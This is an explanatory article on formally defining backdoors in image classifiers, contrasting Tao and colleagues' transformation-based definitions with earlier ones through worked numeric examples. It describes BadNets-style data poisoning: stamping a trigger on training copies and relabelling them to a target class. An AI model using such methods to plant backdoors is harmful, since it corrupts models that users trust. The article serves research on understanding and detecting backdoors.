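# Defining a backdoor as one input transformation that moves a victim class to a target class

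## Classifiers, decision boundaries and backdoor attacks

A backdoor is a hidden flaw that makes a neural network give a particular wrong answer whenever its input carries a particular change. A road-sign recogniser with a backdoor might classify every sign correctly until someone sticks a yellow square on a stop sign, which it then classifies as a speed limit. Researchers first demonstrated such flaws in deep networks in 2017, and for several years they described a backdoor mainly by how an attacker had put it there. In 2022, in *Model Orthogonalization*, Tao, Liu and colleagues proposed defining a backdoor as one transformation that moves inputs of a victim class to a target class. This definition refers only to the finished network and its inputs. Most of the work around it concerns image classifiers, and the ideas behind it are easiest to explain with images.

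### Classifiers and their boundaries

A computer can store a greyscale image as a list of numbers, one for each pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, measure 28 by 28 pixels, so each is a vector of 784 numbers. Colour images need three numbers per pixel, so a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a vector of 150,528 numbers.

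A classifier is a function that takes such a vector and returns one label from a fixed list. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes a network that first computes a score for every class, with the scores adding up to 1, and then returns the class with the highest score as the label. For a classifier M and an image x, M(x) is the label. The scores depend on the network's weights, often millions of them, which training adjusts so that the network's labels match a large set of labelled examples as closely as possible. The trainer then measures accuracy, the share of correct labels, on images held back from training. After that, the weights stay fixed and M is an ordinary mathematical function.

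A decision boundary is the set of inputs at which a classifier's label changes from one class to another. Suppose each image has only two pixels, so it is a point (x1, x2) in a square, and the classifier labels it "dark" when x1 + x2 is less than 1 and "bright" otherwise. The boundary is the line x1 + x2 = 1. The image (0.2, 0.3) is on the dark side. Adding 0.3 to both pixels gives (0.5, 0.6), whose sum is 1.1, so the label changes to "bright". The same addition moves the darker image (0.1, 0.2) to (0.4, 0.5), which is still dark. Adding 0.4 to both pixels moves both images across the boundary. A shift that must work for several images usually has to be larger than the shift needed for the easiest one.

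In a real network, the boundary is a folded surface in a space of hundreds or many thousands of dimensions. Nobody can draw it, so researchers study it by altering images and recording where the predicted label changes.

### Four measures of a change

That makes it necessary to measure how far an image has moved. Let v be the list of differences between the changed image and the original, pixel by pixel. Four measures are in common use:

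- L0 counts the pixels that changed at all.
- L1 adds up the sizes of the changes, ignoring their signs.
- L2 is the ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- L-infinity is the largest change to any single pixel.

L1 and L2 are given by the formula ‖v‖p = (Σ|vi|^p)^(1/p) with p set to 1 or 2, and L-infinity is its limit as p grows. L0, the number of changed pixels, is not strictly a norm because doubling a change should double its norm, but the number of changed pixels stays the same. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) incorrectly gives the reason as a violation of the triangle inequality, which L0 satisfies.

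Here are two changes to a four-pixel image, one concentrated on two pixels and one spread evenly over all four:

| Change v | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0) | 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) | 4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The concentrated change is smaller under L0 and L1, and the spread-out change is smaller under L2 and L-infinity. So whether a change is small depends on the norm. A sticker is small in L0 and large in L-infinity, while faint noise over the whole picture is the reverse. Carlini and Wagner point out that no such measure matches human perception perfectly. For instance, shifting a detailed photograph one pixel to the left can be a large change under all four norms but almost invisible to a person.

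### The BadNets attack

The US standards institute, NIST (2025), uses "poisoning" for attacks on a machine-learning system during its training. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or alters training examples. Early poisoning attacks, such as those on spam filters, aimed to make the whole system worse, which its owner could notice by measuring accuracy. A backdoor attack leaves overall accuracy unchanged.

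In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) consider a user who cannot afford to train a large network and hires someone else to do it. The user specifies the architecture, gets the trained weights back, and accepts them if the network is accurate enough on private test images. A dishonest trainer chooses a trigger, such as a small bright patch, and a target label. They copy a random portion of the training images, stamp the patch on each copy, and change the copies' labels to the target. Then they train the network in roughly the usual way on the original images and the stamped copies. Since the patch perfectly predicts the false label, the network can reduce its training error by learning that association alongside the real task. The architecture is still the one the user specified, so the backdoor is entirely in the weights.

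Gu and colleagues first tried this on MNIST with a network that was 99.5 percent accurate. One of their triggers was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which they had checked was always dark in the ordinary images. They ran the attack for all 90 ordered pairs of digits, for example making the network classify triggered 1s as 5s. Error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points compared with the original network, and in some cases fell. Error on triggered images, measured against the attacker's false labels, never exceeded 0.09 percent. In a harder variant, the attacker's label for each triggered digit was the next digit up, and the network still gave that label for more than 99 percent of triggered images. Triggered copies had to make up only 10 percent of the training set.

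MNIST is a toy problem, and a network can easily learn to respond to a pixel that is otherwise always dark. The second experiment used photographs of US traffic signs, with a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower as the trigger, each about the size of a Post-it note. The three backdoored networks labelled between 90.3 and 94.2 percent of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean images was 87.1 to 90.2 percent, compared with 90.0 percent for a network without a backdoor. In the network backdoored with the bomb, however, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3 to 76.3 percent, which a user who checked each class separately might well have noticed. Gu and colleagues also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it stuck to it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95 percent confidence.

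The backdoor appeared in the traffic-sign networks as groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that became active only when the trigger was present. It partly survived retraining. After the final layers of a US network with a backdoor meant to produce arbitrary wrong labels were retrained on clean Swedish signs, the network's accuracy was 74.9 percent on clean signs and 61.6 percent on triggered ones. For a network without a backdoor, retrained the same way, accuracy was only 2.5 points lower on triggered signs.

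An attacker can succeed with much less control than a hired trainer has. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017), the attacker knew neither the face-recognition model nor its training data and could only add some images to the training set. About 50 poisoned images in a training set of some 600,000 were enough to make the model identify more than 90 percent of faces carrying the trigger as the person the attacker had picked. The basic method also works on classifiers other than neural networks. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports success on 96.67 to 100 percent of triggered images across several kinds of classifier, including random forests and linear support vector machines, while accuracy on clean MNIST images changed by no more than 1.15 percentage points.

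### The patch as a formula

Stamping a patch is itself a function, from images to images. In 2019 Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, wrote it in a form that Tao and colleagues later adopted:

T(x) = (1 − m)x + m·d

Here d is the pattern, an image holding the patch's colours, and m is the mask, which gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1. The multiplication works pixel by pixel. Where m is 0 the original pixel stays, where m is 1 the pattern replaces it, and a value in between mixes the two. On a four-pixel image:

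| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image x | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Mask m | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Pattern d | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Result T(x) | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The third pixel becomes 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.2, and the fourth becomes 0 × 0.6 + 1 × 1 = 1. The single-pixel trigger on MNIST uses the same formula with a mask that is 1 at one pixel and 0 at the other 783.

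The patch changed this image by (0, 0, −0.2, 0.4), which has an L1 norm of 0.6. On an image whose last two pixels were 0.8 and 1.0, the same patch would change only the third pixel, by −0.4, for an L1 norm of 0.4. The size of the change therefore depends partly on the pixels the patch covers. Wang and colleagues instead measure the L1 norm of the mask, which is the same for every image (here, 1.5).

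### Attack success rate

The usual score for a backdoor is its attack success rate, the share of transformed inputs that the classifier assigns to the target class. For a victim class a and a target class b, this is the fraction of test images x of class a for which M(T(x)) = b. When the trigger is meant to work on inputs from any class, *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2022) uses test images from all classes except the target, since an image already in the target class would count as a success without any backdoor. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) restricts the count further to inputs that the model classified correctly before the trigger was added, so that ordinary mistakes do not inflate the rate.

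It also helps to compare a backdoored network with a clean one, because a sticker lowers accuracy a little just by covering part of the picture. When Gu and colleagues ran signs with the yellow square through the clean network, its average accuracy dropped from 90.0 to 82.0 percent. For a network with a backdoor meant to produce arbitrary wrong labels, accuracy on such signs was 1.3 percent.

A transformation can also achieve a high success rate by replacing the whole input. If the mask is 1 everywhere, T(x) equals d for every x, and if d is a clear picture of a bird, any decent classifier will label it "bird" every time. Tao and colleagues exclude such replacements as too obvious to make a meaningful attack. We can therefore learn about the model from the success rate only if we also consider the size of the change.

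### Adversarial examples

Small changes can also fool a network that nobody has tampered with. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took a correctly classified image x and a wrong label l, and searched for the smallest change r, measured in L2, such that M(x + r) = l and every pixel of x + r stayed between 0 and 1. They called the resulting images adversarial examples. An adversarial example is thus computed for one particular input, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still uses the term in this sense.

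The search succeeded for every image tested on every network studied, with changes that were hard to see. For one small MNIST network, changes with a root mean square of 0.058 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero, while stronger random noise, at 0.1 per pixel, caused no errors. The boundary is evidently very close to these images in certain directions and much farther away in most others.

In the two-pixel example, adding 0.06 to both pixels pushes (0.4, 0.5) over the line but not (0.1, 0.2). Wang and colleagues use this difference to distinguish adversarial changes, which are suited to one image and fail on others, from backdoor triggers, which work on many images. They add that a backdoor requires tampering with the model, while an adversarial attack does not. The number of images affected doesn't always distinguish the two, because untampered networks also have universal adversarial perturbations,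 single small changes that cause errors on most images.

A model's training history is also of little help to someone who has to judge the model. Attackers can poison the training data with false labels, but they have other methods. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) describes clean-label attacks, in which the poisoned examples keep their true labels. Gu and colleagues allowed their dishonest trainer to set weights by hand, and NIST lists tampering with the training code. Someone who downloads the finished network sees none of this, yet the early definitions depend on it. Wang and colleagues define a backdoor as a hidden pattern that somebody trained into the network, and *BadNets* formally compares the network's outputs with those of an honestly trained counterpart, which the user does not have. The user has the function M and some labelled images to test it on, so a usable definition should state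 which property of M alone makes the model backdoored.

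## The definition, clause by clause

Tao and colleagues state their definition for a classifier M, a victim class a and a target class b. A backdoor from a to b is a transformation T: R^d → R^d such that

M(T(x)) = b for every sample x of class a,

and the backdoor is stealthy if ‖T(x) − x‖ is small. R^d is the set of all lists of d numbers, so T takes in one image and returns another of the same format. The double bars can stand for any of the norms described above.

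A sample of class a is an input whose correct label is a, regardless of how M labels it, and it comes from the same distribution as the training and test images. T can do anything to random noise or to images of a third class. Stealth is a separate condition, so a very large transformation that moves every sample of class a to class b is still a backdoor, though not a stealthy one. Tao and colleagues give no threshold for "small" and don't say whether the change must be small for every x or only on average.

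### Earlier formalizations

Gu and colleagues had described the trigger in *BadNets* as a yes-or-no property of inputs, where P(x) = 1 if x carries the trigger and P(x) = 0 if it does not. Wherever P(x) = 1, the backdoored network must return a label l(x) that differs from the honestly trained network's label. The property P identifies stop signs with a yellow square but does not pair each one with the same sign without the square. The definition therefore specifies no change whose size could be measured, and no victim class.

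The 2017 poisoning paper by Chen and colleagues defines an attack using a target label, a key k, and a function Σ that turns the key into a set of backdoor instances. The attack succeeds if the model gives the target label to members of Σ(k) with high probability, for example above 90 percent. In one variant, the key is a photo of the attacker's own face, and Σ(k) contains every version of that photo in which each pixel value differs from the original by at most 5 on a scale of 0 to 255. This variant does not transform pictures of other people. In the other variant, the key is a pattern, such as a pair of glasses, and a function Π(k, x) puts the pattern on an arbitrary image x. With the glasses held fixed, Π maps images to images, so it has the form of T. The simplest example is Π(k, x) = αk + (1 − α)x, which blends the pattern into the image with strength α.

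In one of their attacks, Chen and colleagues blended glasses into the poisoned training images at α = 0.2, to make the glasses hard for people to notice, and then attacked at α = 1. The transformation that planted the backdoor therefore differed from the one that exploited it, and only the second matters under the 2022 definition.

Set-based definitions are still in use. *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (2025) describes an attacker with a target label and a set X* of backdoor instances, and defines the attack success rate as the share of X* that receives the target label.

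The closest earlier definition is in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, by a different group (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018). It uses a source class (the victim class), a target class t and a trigger function f_T, and requires the poisoned network to label f_T(i) as t for inputs i of the source class. The poisoned network must also give the same label as the clean one on every input without the trigger. Taken literally, this last condition excludes even some of the networks in *BadNets*, whose error on clean images differed slightly from that of the original network.

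Newer work still commonly uses trigger functions and assumes an attacker. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) sets two conditions on the altered training data. Training on it should make models vulnerable to the trigger function, and it should not change their performance on clean inputs by much. The second condition is called "imperceptibility", although it doesn't concern whether people can see the trigger. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* also uses a function from inputs to inputs and a target label that the attacker chooses. Tao and colleagues keep the function, drop the attacker and the clean counterpart, and add a limit on size.

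### One T for all x

Tao and colleagues describe the transformation as "uniform". The meaning lies in the order of two phrases:

- Backdoor: there is a T such that, for every x of class a, M(T(x)) = b.
- Targeted adversarial examples: for every x of class a, there is a change r such that M(x + r) = b.

It is the difference between one coat that fits everybody in a family and everybody having a coat that fits.

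A small example with four-pixel images shows how using the same transformation for every image affects the size of the change. Suppose the correct label is "bright" if the pixels add up to 2 or more, and "dark" otherwise. In all ordinary images the fourth pixel is black (0). The model M adds up the pixels but counts the fourth one four times, so it answers "bright" when x1 + x2 + x3 + 4·x4 is at least 2. M makes no mistakes on ordinary images, because their fourth pixel is 0. Suppose four dark images have first three pixels that add up to 0.6, 1.2, 0.1 and 1.5. For M to call them bright, the fourth pixel must be raised to at least 0.35, 0.2, 0.475 and 0.125 respectively. A patch that sets the pixel to the same value in every image needs at least 0.475, the largest of the four.

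A fixed patch is the standard example of a static backdoor, in which the trigger does not depend on the input. In a dynamic backdoor, the function might use a different position and different colours for each photograph, depending on its content. Tao and colleagues include both kinds in the definition but mostly study static backdoors.

"Uniform" can mean two things. In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020), a "fixed uniform trigger" is the same pattern on every image, and the paper presents its own attack as the opposite. An attack is input-aware if the trigger is a function of the clean image. Ordinary patches meet this condition, because a constant is also a function of the image. A strictly input-aware attack must therefore also use patterns that differ enough from image to image, and a trigger made for one image must not work on another. Such an attack is not uniform in the 2020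 sense, but it is uniform in the wider sense that Tao, Wang and colleagues use in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), since one fixed generator computes all the patterns. They explicitly describe a fixed transformation that may change different inputs differently and by a lot.

Even static backdoors do not always change every image by the same amount. Tao and colleagues remark in *Model Orthogonalization* that ‖T(x) − x‖ is constant for a static backdoor, which is true if T adds the same vector to each image. A patch replaces pixels, so the size of the change generally depends on the image, as the earlier mask example showed.

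The order of quantifiers also separates label-specific from universal backdoors. A label-specific backdoor works on one victim class. A universal backdoor is a single T that works on every class other than the target, so it is also a label-specific backdoor from each of those classes. The converse fails for patches, since a model might have one patch that turns dogs into cats and another that turns birds into cats, but no patch that does both. Tao and colleagues define backdoors between pairs of classes because this is the more general case.

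### Replacing the whole input

The limit on size rules out replacing every input with the same clear picture of a bird. Without it, every decent classifier would have a backdoor between every pair of its classes, and no one could learn anything about a particular model from the definition.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2022) raised this objection in *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection*. The definition then in common use had no size limit. It required only that the backdoored model f_b give the target label t to A(x), where A is the trigger function, and that t differ from the correct label of x. A function that replaces x with an image of the target class meets both requirements, so even a clean model would count as backdoored.

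Their remedy is to compare two models. Tang and colleagues write f_P for the benign model and require

f_b(A(x)) = t, where f_P(x) ≠ t and f_P(A(x)) ≠ t.

The picture of the bird no longer qualifies, because the benign model also labels it "bird". What else the remedy excludes depends on what f_P is. Tang and colleagues describe it as a benign model that outputs the correct label. If f_P is a real network trained on clean data, it can never have a backdoor by this definition, because putting f_P in place of f_b requires f_P(A(x)) both to equal t and not to equal t. If f_P just stands for the correct label, a clean network can have a backdoor wherever it mislabels A(x).

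Tang and colleagues also define a backdoor region, the set of inputs on which the trigger has its effect. On inputs outside the region, the backdoored model must treat the triggered version as the benign model would. A backdoor from stop signs to speed limits therefore must not change how the model classifies triggered yield signs. By contrast, the 2022 definition of Tao and colleagues also counts a T that makes the model classify every kind of sign as a speed limit as a backdoor from stop signs to speed limits.

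For someone who has only downloaded a network, a size limit is more practical than a comparison with f_P. But size is an imperfect proxy for whether the altered image still shows an a. A small change, such as adding two short strokes at a fixed place on the left, might turn many handwritten 3s into 8s, and M would then be right to answer "8".

### An attack on each image is also a function

A second kind of transformation also satisfies the definition trivially, and the size limit does not exclude it. A search like the one by Szegedy and colleagues starts from an image x and looks for a nearby image that the network labels b. Let T(x) be the image it returns. If the attacker fixes the random seed, the search always returns the same result for the same image, so T is a single function from R^d to R^d. It sends every x of class a to b wherever the search succeeds, and ‖T(x) − x‖ is tiny. T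 therefore meets the definition of a stealthy backdoor as written, and a network would have stealthy backdoors between all its classes merely because it has adversarial examples.

In the four-pixel example, this T sets the fourth pixel to (2 − x1 − x2 − x3)/4. For the four dark images this gives 0.35, 0.2, 0.475 and 0.125, the same values as before. T is one rule for all images, and its average change is smaller than that of any fixed patch that works on all four.

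As a matter of logic, if for every x there is a suitable r, then there is a function that assigns a suitable r to each x. So "one T works for every x" and "for every x there is a suitable r" are equivalent as long as T may be any function. Requiring a single T adds a constraint only if T has to come from some limited family.

Tao and colleagues clearly do not mean to include such attacks. *Model Orthogonalization* contrasts stamping a pattern with adversarial attacks, which must generate a new perturbation for each input. It then considers only static backdoors, where T must be a fixed patch, so the objection does not apply. The objection does apply to the broader definition of 2024, which is meant to cover dynamic triggers. In *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Cheng and colleagues write that uniformity distinguishes backdoors from many adversarial attacks that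 compute a perturbation for each sample, but their formula allows any function from inputs to inputs as the trigger. The restriction comes from their search, which considers only two forms of function, with coefficients that stay fixed after the search ends.

The definition could also forbid T to consult M, but it would probably still need to limit how complicated T may be. The ban matches the practical difference between a stamp and an adversarial search quite well, because a stamp works on a new photograph without access to the model, while a search has to query the model again. Without a limit on complexity, though, T could contain a copy of M's weights or be a second network trained to imitate the search.

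Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, accept the wide reading. For them a trigger is a function π such that

d(π(x), x) ≤ ε1 and P(M(π(x)) = b) ≥ 1 − ε2,

where d is a distance and ε1 and ε2 are small constants. They deliberately prescribe no form for π, and they count as a trigger the result of an optimization that runs separately on each image. To tell such triggers from ordinary adversarial examples, they check whether the change pushes the network's internal activations in the same direction as the trigger that the attacker trained into it. One needs to know that original trigger to apply the check, so it is of no use for deciding whether an unfamiliar model has a backdoor.

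### Most samples instead of every sample

No realistic trigger works on every image of a class, and the experiments do not require one to. In *Model Orthogonalization*, Tao and colleagues take 100 images of the victim class and accept a transformation that moves 90 of them to the target class.

Whether the transformation must move every image in the victim class or may miss some affects how large it has to be. If it must move every image, the hardest one to move determines the size, even if that image is a blurred photograph or a labelling error. In the four-pixel example, a patch that must move all four dark images needs a value of 0.475, while a patch that may miss one needs only 0.35. A backdoor's size is therefore hard to interpret without its success rate.

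The success rate also depends on which images it is measured on. If an optimizer has adjusted T until it works on 90 of 100 images, T will probably work less often on new images of the same class. In the 2024 experiments, Tao and colleagues found most of their triggers using 300 images for ImageNet models and 100 for CIFAR-10 models (two standard collections of photographs). They then computed the success rate on the whole test set or, for label-specific triggers, on all test images of the victim class.

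### The 2024 definition

The 2024 definition has three conditions. With M, T, a and b as before, y for the correct label, and H for a function that labels images as a human would, they are:

- Functionality: E[L(M(x), y)] ≤ η, with the average over all inputs.
- Exploitability and trigger uniformity: E[L(M(T(x)), b)] ≤ τ, with the average over inputs of class a.
- Human perception stability: E[L(H(T(x)), H(x))] ≤ γ, with the average over all inputs.

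A model has a backdoor vulnerability if some transformation T satisfies all three conditions. E stands for the average, and η, τ and γ are small thresholds without fixed values. For a universal backdoor, the average in the second condition is taken over all classes.

L is a classification loss such as cross-entropy, which is −ln p when the model assigns probability p to the label in question. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, 0.9 gives 0.11, and 0.5 gives 0.69. Functionality therefore means M usually assigns high probability to the correct label, and exploitability means it usually assigns high probability to b after T changes the input.

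The second condition replaces "every x" with an average. If M does not label T(x) as b, then b has a probability of at most 0.5, so the loss is at least 0.69. When the average loss is at most τ, the share of such failures therefore cannot exceed τ/0.69. For τ = 0.069, that guarantees a success rate of at least 90 percent. But a high success rate does not guarantee a low average loss. If a trigger works perfectly on 90 percent of images but b has a probability of only 0.00005 on the rest, the loss on each failure is about 10 and the average is about 1. Tao and colleagues report success rates in their experiments, so in practice they would accept such a trigger.

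Human perception stability means that a person would give the transformed input the same label, even if they notice the change. A yellow patch on a stop sign is plainly visible, but a person would still call it a stop sign. Tao and colleagues point out that this is weaker than the invisibility usually required of adversarial perturbations, so it allows much larger changes. It also rules out the picture of the bird, because a person who sees a bird where there used to be a dog will change the label.

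Two of the averages run over all classes, which leaves gaps when there are many classes. Suppose a model handles 999 of 1,000 equally common classes well but labels every a as b. Its average loss can still be low, and then the transformation that does nothing, T(x) = x, satisfies all three conditions. The definition would count an ordinary confusion between two classes as a backdoor. Similarly, a T that replaces each image of class a with an image of class b and leaves all other images alone changes the human label for only one image in 1,000, so whether it passes depends on γ. Averaging the third condition over class a and counting only inputs that M labels correctly to begin with would close both gaps.

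### A distance in place of the human judge

Nobody has the function H. One would need a formula that agrees with people about every altered image, including very strange ones, and an automated search would have to evaluate it again and again. Anyone who had such a formula could use it as the classifier. Tao and colleagues call the definition conceptually important but impractical for this reason, and give a second, "pragmatic" version in which a distance replaces the third condition:

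Φ(h(T(x)), h(x)) ≤ β

Here h converts an image into a description, Φ is the distance between two descriptions, and β is a small threshold. Tao and colleagues call the set of possible descriptions, together with Φ, a regulation space. Φ has to be a metric, which means that distinct points have a distance above zero, the distance is the same in both directions, and a detour through a third point is never shorter. The number of changed pixels is a metric, even though it is not a norm.

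For a patch, h leaves the image as it is and Φ counts changed pixels. These choices would work poorly for a colour filter like those on Instagram, which changes nearly every pixel but leaves the picture recognisable. Tao and colleagues therefore describe the image by its style, which can be as simple as the mean and standard deviation of its pixels, and measure the L2 distance between styles. Suppose a filter brightens every pixel of a 224 by 224 greyscale image by 0.1. All 50,176 pixels change, and the L2 distance between the images is 22.4. The distance between their styles is only 0.1, because the mean rises by 0.1 and the standard deviation stays the same.

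The 2022 definition is thus a special case in which the description is the image itself and the distance is a norm. Most of the attacks that Tao and colleagues classify use the pixels themselves as the description and differ in the norm: L0 for patches, L2 for slight warping, and L-infinity for blending in a faint pattern.

The substitution is far from exact, because two quite different images can have the same mean and standard deviation. If we adjust the brightness and contrast of a bird picture until both numbers match those of x, and the pixels stay within the permitted range, the distance in style is zero. M still classifies the picture as a bird, and so would a person. The distance therefore does not exclude the trivial replacement of x with a bird picture. Excluding it requires either limiting the form of the functions in the search or using a finer description, such as one based on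 a network's internal activations, which Tao and colleagues also mention.

The threshold can also be too generous. In experiments, Tao and colleagues accept a trigger if it is no larger than the corresponding trigger that earlier attackers had trained into models. Composite attacks cover half of one picture with half of another, so the threshold for them allows a change to 50 percent of the pixels. They comment that it is unsurprising when such a large change alters the model's answer. It is hard to say how a person should classify such a picture, and the definition does not resolve this without H.

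### Four images under all the conditions

We can check the whole definition on the four-pixel model, because a formula gives the correct label there and can serve as H. M labels all ordinary images correctly, so functionality holds. The table gives M's label and then the correct label after each of four transformations. The first two set the fourth pixel to a fixed value, the third replaces the image with (0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0), and the last sets the fourth pixel using the formula that computes it from the other three.

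| Dark image | Patch of 0.4 | Patch of 0.5 | Replacement | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0) | bright / dark | bright / dark | bright / bright | bright / dark |
| (0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0) | bright / dark | bright / dark | bright / bright | bright / dark |
| (0, 0.1, 0, 0) | dark / dark | bright / dark | bright / bright | bright / dark |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0) | bright / dark | bright / bright | bright / bright | bright / dark |
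| Success rate | 75% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Correct label unchanged | 100% | 75% | 0% | 100% |
| Average L2 change | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.29 |

The weaker patch fails on the third image, which is almost black. The stronger one works on all four but makes the last image so light that "bright" becomes the correct answer. A patch of 0.48 would work on all four without making the last image that light. The replacement fails the human test completely and is also the largest change on average. But on the last image its L2 size is 0.54, hardly more than the strong patch's 0.50, so a limit on L2 would not reliably separate the two, while a limit of one changed pixel would.

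The formula has the smallest average change and meets every condition in the table, so only a restriction on T could exclude it as a backdoor.

### What each version leaves out

| Version | Who made the backdoor | Secrecy | Accuracy on clean inputs | Limit on the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues, 2017 | A dishonest trainer | Secret trigger | Required | None |
| Chen and colleagues, 2017 | An attacker | Key may be secret | Required | None |
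| Chen and colleagues, 2018 | Someone who poisons the data | Not a condition | Same labels as the clean model | None |
| Tao and colleagues, 2022 | Left open | Left open | Left open | Small, if stealthy |
| Tao and colleagues, 2024 | Left open | Left open | Required | Human label, or a distance |

Tao and colleagues (2024) deliberately leave the attacker out of the definition, so two networks with identical weights have the same backdoors even if someone tampered with the training of only one. They compare backdoors to software vulnerabilities, which an intruder can exploit whether somebody planted them or a programmer made an honest mistake. They still distinguish injected from inherent backdoors by the model's history, since an injected backdoor requires malicious tampering with the data or the training.

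The original idea of a backdoor included secrecy, by analogy with a hidden password in a computer program. In their 2017 experiments, Chen and colleagues also measured how often the attack worked with a wrong key, and wanted that rate to be zero. Neither definition by Tao and colleagues includes such a test, so a model with a thousand triggers that anyone could find qualifies just as well as a model with one trigger that only its maker knows. The cryptographic backdoors in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) do require a secret key.

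The 2022 definition has no accuracy condition, so it does not distinguish a useful model with a hidden weakness from a useless one. If M is broken and labels every input b, then T(x) = x is a backdoor of size zero from every other class to b. This does little harm in *Model Orthogonalization*, where the models are reasonably accurate and Tao and colleagues report their accuracy separately.

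## Class distance and the decision boundary

Some pairs of classes need a much larger trigger than others. Tao and colleagues express this as a class distance, the size of the smallest backdoor from class a to class b:

‖a → b‖ = min over T of E‖T(x) − x‖

T ranges over all backdoors from a to b, and E is the average over inputs x of class a. In principle, one would list every transformation that moves class a to class b, compute how much each changes the images of a on average, and keep the smallest average.

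If T can be any function, including an adversarial attack on each image, the class distance is the average distance from each image to the nearest point that the model labels b. It is a separate quantity from that average only if T must apply the same stamp to every image, as in the experiments of Tao and colleagues.

The simplest stamp adds one fixed vector v to each image. This shifts the whole class by v without rotating or squeezing it, and some images cross the decision boundary. The class distance is the length of the shortest v that moves enough images across.

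### Two classes on a line

Suppose each input is a single number, and the model answers a below 0 and b above 0. Inputs of class a are normally distributed with mean −3 and standard deviation 1, and inputs of class b with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. To make the model answer b on inputs of class a, we add a fixed number to all of them, and to make it answer a on inputs of class b, we subtract a fixed number from all of them. The table shows how large each number must be.

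| Share of the class that crosses | From a to b | From b to a |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 4.28 | 1.64 |
| 99% | 5.33 | 2.16 |
| 99.9% | 6.09 | 2.55 |
| 100% | no finite shift | no finite shift |

Each entry is the distance from the class mean to the boundary plus a multiple of the standard deviation. The multiple is 0 for half the class, 1.28 for 90 percent and 2.33 for 99 percent. The last row has no finite entry because a normal distribution is unbounded, so for any shift, some inputs lie too far from the boundary to cross it. Real images have pixel values between 0 and 1, which limits the shift, but a few odd images could still make it very large. Measuring a class distance therefore requires choosing a success rate below 100 percent.

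The two directions differ in this example because class a is farther from the boundary and more spread out. Tao and colleagues illustrate the asymmetry with two clouds of points and an arrow from the centre of each cloud across the boundary. They describe the class distance as the distance from the centre of the class to the boundary. That is a good first approximation, but in the line example an arrow of that length moves only half the class. To move 90 percent of class a, the arrow must be 43 percent longer. Because class distance is asymmetric, it is not a mathematical metric.

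The line example also covers flat boundaries in any number of dimensions if we measure shifts in L2. Only movement at right angles to a flat boundary brings an image closer to it, so we can ignore all other directions. Other norms give different answers. In the four-pixel model used earlier, the answer is "bright" when x1 + x2 + x3 + 4·x4 is at least 2, and the darkest of the four dark images has a score of 0.1. A shared shift must therefore raise the score by 1.9:

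| Norm | Smallest shift that moves all four images | Size |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | (0, 0, 0, 0.475) | 0.475 |
| L2 | (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4) | 0.436 |
| L-infinity | (0.271, 0.271, 0.271, 0.271) | 0.271 |

Minimising the L1 norm tends to put the whole change into the most influential pixel, as a small patch does, while minimising the L-infinity norm tends to spread a faint change across every pixel. Two researchers who use different norms could therefore get different class distances for the same model and even disagree about which pair of classes is closest.

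Another source of asymmetry in this model is the fourth pixel, which is black in all ordinary images, so a trigger can brighten it but not darken it. A dark image with a score of 1.6 becomes "bright" when the fourth pixel rises by 0.1. A bright image with a score of 2.4 can become "dark" only if the other three pixels lose more than 0.4 in total.

### Class distance and the margin

An input's margin is its distance to the decision boundary. Many methods for making classifiers robust try to enlarge margins. Tao and colleagues contrast the margin, measured for a single input, with the class distance, measured for a whole set of inputs.

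On the line with one boundary, all images of class a cross in the same direction, so a shift of 4.28 moves exactly those whose margin is below 4.28 across it. This relation between shift and margin no longer holds when images cross in different directions. Suppose a class is normal around 0 with standard deviation 1, and the model labels everything below −4 or above 4 as b. If each input may take its own shortest route, inputs left of 0 go left and the others go right. The average route is 4 minus the average of |x|, which is 4 − 0.80 = 3.20, and 90 percent of inputs need less than 3.87. A shared shift to the right brings the inputs on the right closer to their nearest boundary but takes those on the left farther from theirs, so moving 90 percent of the class into b requires a shift of 5.28.

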